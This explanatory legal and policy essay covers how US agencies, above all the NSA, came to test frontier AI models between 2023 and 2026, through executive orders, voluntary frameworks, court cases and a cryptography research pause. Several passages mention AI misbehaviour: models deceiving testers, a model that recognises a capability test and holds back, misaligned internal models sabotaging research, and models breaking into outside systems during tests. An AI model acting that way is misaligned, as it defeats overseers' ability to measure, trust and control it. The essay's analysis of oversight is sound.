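When a developer lets the government test a model before release, the choice of agency affects what the testers look for and how much anyone else learns. In 2023 the Commerce Department was in charge. By the summer of 2026 the NSA had the leading role, although Congress had not passed a law making that change.

### The 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than anyone was then known to have used. The reports covered the training run, the security of the weights and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from companies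 about industries that matter to national defense.

Besides hacking, the dangers in the order included help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and models that could escape human control through deception. A developer whose red-team tests showed a large model deceiving people would probably have had to report it, even if no foreigner was involved and nobody suspected a crime. No intelligence agency has ever had a similar power to require reports from an American lab.

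Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act could be used to require routine reports on safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025. A later president could try to restore the reports with a new order if Congress has kept the relevant part of the Act in force.

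### The Commerce Department's agreements and the 2024 memorandum

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the AI Safety Institute, a new unit of NIST, access to their major models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude and published reports. The Trump administration renamed the unit CAISI in 2025 and continued the voluntary testing.

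According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI published results voluntarily.

Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 made the civilian AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers who wanted their models tested. The institute's tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and harmful actions a model took on its own. The memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to build classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was responsible for testing nuclear risks. This roughly followed the 1987 division between NIST and the NSA, since a civilian agency dealt with private companies while the NSA did classified work.

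### The contest of May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model disrupted that arrangement. It could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, so Anthropic gave a preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally. The NSA soon began testing it too, and officials began to argue over who should examine the next such model.

The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a center to evaluate new models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but Commerce officials resisted. In the same week, CAISI took down a web page announcing new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, reportedly because of "sensitivity" at the White House. The Washington Post's sources described the dispute as a knife fight, which gave *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) its title.

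A center under the DNI would have had a weaker legal basis than one at the NSA. The NSA's protective work gives it a reason other than foreign intelligence to examine American models, and the DNI's office has no comparable duty.

Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 with technology executives present. The draft gave the government 90 days with a model. He canceled the event a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar, reportedly led the opposition to the draft. Trump signed a revised version on June 2 with no ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported.

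### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 2 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is mostly about securing government networks. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with help from the NSA and others, to find software flaws and coordinate their repair.

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, 60 days, until August 1, to design the testing system. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI, and section 3 does not mention the DNI, so both sides of the May dispute lost something. In *Noteworthy* (2026), a set of comments on the order from the Washington think tank CNAS, Daniel Remler calls it "a mystery" that CAISI is not at least a joint leader.

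Section 3(a) creates a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, but what that phrase covers is slightly unclear. The preceding sentence is about determining the threshold, but most commentators assume that the director also decides which models exceed it. The two jobs would be nearly the same if the benchmark produced a single score, but they would differ if the results needed interpretation.

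The director must consult several officials, none of whom has a veto. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS points out that the order has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between a company and the government over the label. A company could not sue to enforce the order either, because section 5 contains the usual statement that the order creates no rights.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, another think tank, objects that the label is not voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He is right about released models, because the NSA can buy access to them like any other customer, but it would have much more trouble scoring an unreleased model without the developer's help. The order attaches no penalty to the label, although a customer or an export official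 might still treat it as a warning.

Section 3(b) describes the voluntary part. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids, and it can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners may get the model well before the public does. Sacks welcomed the shorter access period because labs could comply without delaying releases.

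The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The conditions on use are valuable to a developer because they could allow the NSA to test a model but not use it in operations. The order leaves the terms to the framework and each company's negotiations.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for requiring a license, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. This makes the clause weaker than the ban on licensing that some press reports describe. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone until the department relented.

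Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It would be hard to apply to an AI agent that broke into a network without being instructed to, because the main federal hacking law generally requires that a person intended to gain access.

| | 2023 order | 2024 memorandum | 2026 order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who leads | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with classified tests at the NSA and the Energy Department | NSA, Treasury and CISA |
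| Can a developer refuse? | Not the reports | Yes | Yes, but not the label |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, hacking, escape from human control | Weapons, hacking, harmful behavior by the model itself | Hacking |
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Rescinded June 2026 | In force |

### What a hacking benchmark misses

The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking ability. James Sanders of CNAS notes that it leaves out biological and other risks. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift away from AI safety (in the sense of giving models human values) and toward protecting AI from outside threats.

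The benchmark is limited as a test for misalignment because it measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do. A model could be an excellent hacker but break into systems only when an authorized person asked. Another could regularly lie to its developer but fall below the threshold because it hacked poorly. The score is still somewhat useful, because a misaligned model is more dangerous if it can hack. But a model that recognized the test and held back would get a misleadingly low score, and a benchmark of ability alone would not reveal this.

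The order also doesn't cover models that companies keep for their own staff, because access under section 3(b) depends on a plan to release the model to someone outside. Sanders warns that this could push labs toward more internal use. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, estimates that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. It adds that the government has no view into a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

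The institute is mainly concerned about theft and misuse by employees, but internal models also pose a misalignment risk. Companies use them to write code and do AI research, and a misaligned model could sabotage that work before anyone outside the company had tested it.

It suggests three remedies. Officials could read the phrase "under development" in section 3(b) broadly and ask for internal models under the voluntary framework. The president could require companies to submit them. Companies could also report regularly on what their internal models can do. The broad reading needs no new law. Required submission would need authority other than Executive Order 14409, and so would reporting if it were compulsory. Biden's use of the Defense Production Act is the obvious precedent for compulsory reports, though that Act is a less natural basis for making a company hand over the model itself.

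### NSPM-11

Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion directive on how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum and so ended the role that memorandum had given the civilian institute as the main contact for testing.

NSPM-11 comes closer to addressing misalignment than the order does. It requires that any AI the national security agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is nearly a definition of alignment. The NSA and the DNI had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. So the NSA has clear instructions to check whether a model does what its users intend, but only if the government is adopting that model.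 The agency's older authority to test what it buys has the same limit.

The directive also has the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments partner with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI, including from rivals who copy a model by querying it. The partners might share intelligence on threats, run joint red-team exercises, strengthen data centers or help vet staff. A joint exercise could easily reveal misaligned behavior, but the directive does not list finding it as a purpose.

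In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the directive's drafters of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in the passages on civil liberties.

### The August framework and "all the models"

The White House met Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4 to review the finished voluntary framework, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). The White House also told developers that month that the program would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This exclusion is strange because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers but cannot recall downloaded copies.

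The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland later that summer that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. He did not name any companies or claim that any had already handed over an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving it for security testing.

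The developer keeps more control if the model stays on the developer's computers, because it can then see roughly how much the NSA uses the model and can cut off access. If the NSA has its own copy, the developer has to rely on the contract.

Kosiba's remark also shows that the NSA is a customer as well as a tester. The New York Times reported that the agency was using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model could spot weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that wants a model for its own operations may judge it less strictly, or may prefer that nobody else learn exactly what the model can do. But an agency that depends on a model also has a strong reason to find out whether it can be trusted.

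### Less publication, and a lawsuit

In early June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restraining CAISI, which had been told to stop publishing its test results. On June 26 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser to ask them to let CAISI continue. He praised the NSA's skill in cybersecurity and asked for the NSA and CAISI to work together (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also mentioned CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, which warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Companies choosing a model would lose such warnings if CAISI could report only to officials.

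By September the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) links the case to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit critical of the framework, and reports complaints that the agencies had disclosed very little about how they test models for safety.

The plaintiffs will probably have a better chance of getting documents from the Treasury or Homeland Security than from the NSA, whose secrecy statute defeated the request in *EPIC v. NSA*. Those departments have no such statute, although they could still withhold properly classified records, including the benchmark.

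### What the DNI can do as head of the task force

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reports that the task force will coordinate federal work on AI and answer to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. An intelligence chief thus leads all of the government's work on AI, which goes further than the center Cairncross proposed in May.

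The legal change is much smaller. Trump announced the task force in a social media post, and a president cannot give a task force powers over private companies that no statute provides. The statute governing the director of national intelligence covers the intelligence agencies and provides no power to subpoena a developer, inspect a lab or stop a release. The director's authority is limited even over those agencies. Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, calls it "statutorily vague" and notes that the CIA reports to the director but is not clearly under the director's command.

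Contracts give the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) the most leverage over a developer. Under NSPM-11, the DNI must direct intelligence agencies to end, as far as the law allows, their contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that AI should be controllable. A company that kept supplying models that ignored instructions could lose its contracts with intelligence agencies, but it could still train those models and sell them to other customers.

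Other members have stronger powers. One of Clayton's three vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can demand documents from companies and sue them for deceiving customers. The other two are the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Clayton can ask Ferguson to act but cannot use the FTC's powers himself, and the law restricts how the FTC shares documents it has forced companies to hand over. The president can apply more pressure because he won the right in June to fire members of commissions like the FTC.

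This seems to be how the force intends to work. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that it is concentrating on current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Clayton promised a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) says the report will cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches, and that recommendations on using existing powers will follow. The force's charter includes planning for AI threats to society, but also "preventing overregulation". Clayton has rejected calls to slow AI development and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

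The applicable rules are less clear when Clayton's staff collect information for the force. If employees of the DNI's office ask a lab about its safety tests, the Attorney General-approved procedures would seem to apply, because those employees still belong to an intelligence agency. The lab's consent would normally be enough to allow the collection. The procedures would not apply to staff borrowed from the FTC or the Commerce Department who asked the same questions.

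### The September accord

Five days before he announced the force, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signing followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside systems during tests.

The accord has four layers, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in most detail:

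1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

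This fits the problem of misalignment much better than the June order does. It names alignment, begins during training, and covers a model's behavior as well as its ability. However, the four layers give no role to the NSA, the FBI or any other agency. The auditor works with the company, and reports go to its board.

The accord also creates no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

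A public promise can still have legal consequences. The FTC has often sued companies for misleading customers by breaking published promises about privacy or security. It could try the same argument against a signatory that advertised outside audits but never had any done. Such a case would punish the company for misleading people, but would not directly require its models to be safe.

### The NSA or a civilian body

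Most supporters of a large NSA role first point to the agency's skill. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, calling it "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the most capable hacking tools, because the agency is "where our real computational brains are". The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so its staff can judge whether a model's attack would work against a real target. They also know of security flaws and foreign methods that they could not share with an uncleared tester, and a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect.

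That argument is strong for hacking but weaker for other subjects. Uren thinks intelligence agencies should obviously take part, but notes that the NSA is not expert in biological and chemical weapons and argues that the agencies should not run the whole process. Himes also wanted a role for the Commerce Department.

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, makes the fullest case for civilian testing in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives Congress's auditors no role. She also argues that smaller companies and independent researchers cannot learn where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and courts can eventually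 review the records. She would have preferred an order that set a public standard for evaluating AI.

Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify American AI, and Remler shares the worry that choosing the NSA sends allies the wrong message. Because the agency spies on foreigners, a German buyer might reasonably wonder whether the NSA's testers had reported every flaw they found.

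Openness matters even more for misalignment than for hacking. If testers published evidence that a certain kind of training made models deceptive, other developers could avoid that training, though they might also train models to pass the published test. By contrast, criminals could use a method for breaking into banks if the NSA published it. Civilian testing doesn't guarantee openness, since the White House told CAISI to stop publishing, but CAISI normally shared its findings, whereas the NSA normally keeps its findings secret.

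Budd and Uren both favor some combination of CAISI and NSA testing, and existing law allows one. CAISI could lead the testing and publish what it safely could, while the NSA ran the classified hacking tests and lent specialists to CAISI under section 2.6(c) of Executive Order 12333. A president could arrange this with a new order, much as Biden did in 2024, but the next president could undo it just as quickly.

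## 2024 to 2026: consent, data about Americans and pressure on developers

Testing under the June 2026 order depends on the developer's consent, which removes most of the legal obstacles. A search that the owner permits does not breach the Fourth Amendment. FISA's wiretap rules mainly cover interception that no party to the communication has agreed to, and Executive Order 12333 lets agencies collect information about a company that consents. A developer can therefore give the NSA its weights, training logs and test results fairly freely. But it cannot consent for its users, and its consent carries less legal weight if an official obtained it with a threat.

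### Users' conversations

The main statute protecting people who type into a chatbot is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It covers businesses that carry electronic messages, or store or process data, for the public. They may not knowingly give the contents of customers' communications to anyone, or give records about a customer, such as a name and login times, to the government. Users can sue a provider that does so.

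Prosecutors can still get the contents with a warrant. A provider may also disclose them voluntarily in a few situations, including these:

- the sender or a recipient consents, or, for a storage or processing service, the subscriber does;
- the disclosure is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's own rights or property;
- the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

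Under the rule on subscribers, a business customer could consent to sharing transcripts. If a bank runs its help desk on a developer's model, for example, the bank is the subscriber and could agree to share them, even though its customers wrote half of each one. Ordinary users can consent too, but a privacy policy that mentions disclosure "when the law requires it" would not cover a voluntary test, so the developer would do better to ask users to opt in.

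Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. To avoid a Section 702 directive, a company might argue that it is merely a party to its users' conversations. If that is right, the Act would leave it free to share them. The Act also protects stored data only if the provider is not allowed to read the contents for purposes other than storage or processing. Users who let a company train on their chats may therefore have less protection than users who opted out.

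Testers can mostly avoid the problem by writing their own prompts. They can also study how a model behaves when the developer's staff use it to write code, because those transcripts mainly contain the company's information. The developer could search customers' transcripts itself and tell the agency how often the model lied, but the agency would then have to trust the developer's count.

### What a contract adds

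Federal law makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. That protects a developer against leaks, but it does not stop the agency from using the secrets itself. The statute that lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets does not prevent this either, because it exempts lawful government activity. A developer that wants to keep the NSA from using a test copy in operations, or from training another model on the copy's answers, needs to put those limits in the agreement.

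A developer's agreement with the NSA would not cancel its contractual obligations to others. A developer that licensed a news archive for training may have agreed not to share it, and contracts with business customers often restrict disclosure more tightly than the Stored Communications Act does.

### Whether receiving a model means collecting its training data

A frontier model is trained on an enormous amount of text, some of it about named Americans. Agencies count information as collected when they receive it, so an agency that downloaded a model might have collected everything in the training data. It would then have to apply its rules on US persons to all of it.

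In November 2024, ODNI issued interim guidance on whether an agency that acquires an AI model has also collected the model's training data. According to Feldman's *The Collection Fallacy*, the guidance makes the answer depend on the facts, in particular whether the agency has the ability, authority and intention to access the training data in its original form, directly or by reverse-engineering the model. An agency that buys an ordinary commercial model never sees the training data, so it has normally not collected any.

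This works well for an agency that only wants to use the model. It works less well for testers, because one common security test is trying to make a model recite its training data. An NSA team that ran this test would have the intention to extract that data and, when it succeeded, the ability. A sensible reading is that the team collects only the passages it extracts, but the wording Feldman quotes would allow a stricter one.

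The guidance is much stricter when an agency trains a model further on data that its procedures already cover, such as intercepted messages. The rules on searching, keeping and sharing that data then apply, and even a prompt may count as a search. Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues that these rules cannot work for a model. The Defense manual generally allows an agency to keep unreviewed information about US persons for no more than five years. If one document in the training set must be deleted, nobody can reliably remove its influence from the weights without retraining, so the agency might have to discard the whole model. The sharing rules might require every user to be eligible to see the entire training set.

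Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to avoid these problems by buying closed commercial models, which agencies usually cannot inspect properly. Agencies might also connect a model to a separate database that it searches when it answers. The old rules still make sense for that database, because staff can delete a document from it without changing the model.

Feldman proposes two reforms:

1. In the short term, ODNI and the Justice Department would create a safe harbor. An agency would face lighter rules if it could show that its model did not memorize personal data, had passed adversarial tests and filtered its answers.
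2. In the longer term, the Attorney General-approved procedures would distinguish storing a document from learning from it. They would regulate what a user can get out of a model, and not what influenced its weights.

The criticism of the deletion rule is convincing. The safe harbor is riskier than it sounds because, as Feldman concedes, no safeguard is perfect and an agency might be evaluating its own model in secret. Feldman acknowledges that the guidance applies the rules only "where applicable", which might let an agency skip rules that don't fit, but doubts that a cautious lawyer would rely on the phrase. According to Feldman, ODNI committed to reviewing the guidance every six months but has not published a revision.

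The problem may be smaller for safety testing than for intelligence analysis. Testers sometimes train a model further to find out whether it has a hidden ability, but they can use invented examples, which contain no information about real Americans.

### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may ask a company to do almost anything lawful and may argue hard for it, but the Supreme Court has ruled that they may not make threats that suppress speech.

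In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the list, and the distributor pulled the books. The commission could not punish anyone itself, and argued that it had only given advice. The Supreme Court found that the commission had set up a system of informal censorship.

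In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the association alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. It considered Vullo's tone, her power over Lloyd's, whether Lloyd's understood her to be threatening it, and whether she mentioned consequences. An appeals court later rejected the claim against Vullo personally, finding that the law had not been clear enough at the time.

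An AI developer would face a further difficulty because both cases protect speech. Publishing a paper is speech, and a federal appeals court in Ohio held in 2000 that source code can be speech too, but running a private experiment is harder to describe as speech. If an official threatened a lab to make it stop a training run, the lab might do better to argue that no statute gave the official that power.

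Outsiders would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose posts social media companies had restricted could not show that federal pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. A university researcher who lost access to a model after the NSA called its developer would have much the same problem.

### Whether the president could make testing compulsory

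*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued a month before the June order that no existing statute lets the president require developers to submit models for vetting. It considered three candidates and quickly dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject the stretched reading that either would need.

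Ball and Frazier took the Defense Production Act more seriously. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. Title III pays for the production of critical goods. Title VII is the closest fit. It lets the government gather information from companies, including by inspecting their "books, records and properties". But Ball and Frazier read it as a supporting provision, meant for tasks such as finding weak points in supply chains before a war. They concluded that handing over a model does not fit neatly under any of the three titles.

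They called their review preliminary, and the government could argue under Title VII that a model is a company's property and that inspecting it could reveal whether industry can defend itself against AI-assisted hacking. This argument supports inspecting a model better than it supports blocking its release, since a power to gather information does not obviously include a power to forbid a release. A president who acted without any statute would face the precedent of the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

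Ball and Frazier preferred a voluntary test of two or three weeks at CAISI, and thought labs would agree because none would want to be blamed for a cyberattack after skipping the test. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) questions how voluntary such testing can be when developers know that refusing may bring legal and financial retaliation. Its main examples are the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and the Commerce Department's June restrictions on the company's models.

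### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop those terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on February 27, 2026 that he would designate it a "supply chain risk". He also declared that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave existing users six months to phase them out, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026).

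The Pentagon used two statutes, which led to two court cases. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation under a defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff (2026) calls the designation unprecedented. Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and acted arbitrarily. She wrote that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Law&Crime reported that Anthropic lost its claim that the government had violated the separation of powers. According to MeriTalk, the ruling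 left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, by two votes to one. That law lets an agency exclude an information technology supplier when this is necessary to protect national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. It defines the risk as someone sabotaging or otherwise manipulating a product to disrupt or spy on its use. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way. The majority found no free speech violation, because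 the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation.

The rulings conflict on why the government acted, but both can be in effect at the same time. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still blocks the much broader attempt to stop those contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was considering its options after the September decision.

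The trade group CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The concern is reasonable, because the law's wording seems aimed at saboteurs, and Anthropic had told its customer about the restrictions. Under the court's reading, a model can be excluded because its safety training makes it refuse some orders.

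The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would also help an agency that made early testing a condition of its contracts. A developer that refused could lose the business and have no good free-speech claim, but it would have a much stronger claim if it agreed to the tests and lost its contracts for criticizing them in public.

### The pause in research on breaking encryption

In December 2026 reporters revealed that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration went further than testing and asked them to pause, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios column. One worry was that China might steal the results.

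VandeHei was unsure whether all the labs had complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says all three have paused cryptography work at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the agency also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with it.

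Reuters' sources said the NSA had shown the companies proposed rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would be less able to look for weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not find out whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) says the NSA "directed" the companies to limit their research, but adds that the agency's legal authority to do so is unclear.

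The NSA responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies targeting their technology and staff (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The statement is not quite a denial, because the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

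VandeHei also claimed more broadly that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. The column does not name the models or cite any legal power. An official may have blocked a release, or a lab may have decided to wait after a bad test result, and the two are legally very different. The June order does not authorize the NSA to approve or reject models, so a rejection would have required other legal authority or the developer's agreement.

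On the public evidence, the request to pause looks lawful, because the NSA has no regulatory power over the labs and nobody has reported a threat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research happens. But under *Bantam Books*, an agency without power to punish can still coerce, and the labs had watched other departments act against Anthropic earlier in the year. A message mentioning export controls or contracts could turn the request into a threat. The NSA's secrecy statute would make such a message hard for outsiders to obtain.

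There is a good case for a short pause while banks and governments replace vulnerable encryption, but the case for lasting controls is weaker because foreign developers can do the same mathematics. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. A Reuters source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed to attack. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts also think controls would harm national security.

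The demand to see results first raises a separate problem, because the NSA could want to delay fixing a weakness it hoped to exploit. A developer could agree to show the agency its findings provided that the developer can warn affected companies by a fixed date.

### Who could order a halt

Several laws do let officials stop particular activities, but none of these powers belongs to the NSA:

| Power | Who holds it | What it can stop |
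| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | The Commissioner for Patents, at a defense agency's request | Disclosure of an invention in a patent application |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department, or the State Department for military items | Sending technology abroad or releasing it to foreigners in the United States |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | The Energy Department, with court orders sought by the Attorney General | Disclosure of nuclear weapons secrets, even those a private person worked out |
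| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president, in a declared emergency over a foreign threat | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest |

The NSA has used secrecy orders before. In 1978, at its request, the patent office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or risk prison. The office withdrew the order within months after his university protested. In 1981, a panel of academics recommended that researchers voluntarily show cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, much like the first look the agency reportedly wants now. A secrecy order would have limited effect on an AI lab because it applies only after someone seeks a patent, and labs usually protect weights and training methods by keeping them secret. It also forbids disclosure but doesn't necessarily stop the research.

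Export controls are much more useful to the government. According to the Brennan Center, the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 apparently followed another company's warning that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. Anthropic's response showed that a restriction on foreigners can take a model away from everyone. Such a restriction could also halt research at a lab where many engineers hold temporary visas. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual statute on court review of agencies, so a company challenging one would have to rely mainly on constitutional arguments or show that the department had exceeded its powers.

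Under the executive order on classified information, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A lab's own mathematical discoveries would not normally qualify. But if the lab moved the work to a team under an NSA contract, the results might qualify, and the lab's foreign researchers could lose access to their own findings. Reuters' sources said cryptographers from outside the United States feared this.

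None of these powers covers a training run that is dangerous only because the model has begun to deceive its testers. If the lab employed only Americans, used its own computers and had no plans to export or patent anything, officials could ask it to stop and refuse to buy the model. They would probably need a new statute to order it to stop.

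## 2024 to 2026: whether watching for misaligned AI is an intelligence task

An intelligence agency can gain access to a developer with the developer's consent, but it also needs a mission that covers the work, which the developer cannot give it. The NSA may do only the jobs that a statute, an executive order or the president has assigned to it. No published law or order assigns it the job of finding out whether private companies' models act against their developers' intentions. A series of break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed why officials might want somebody to have that job.

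### The break-ins of 2026

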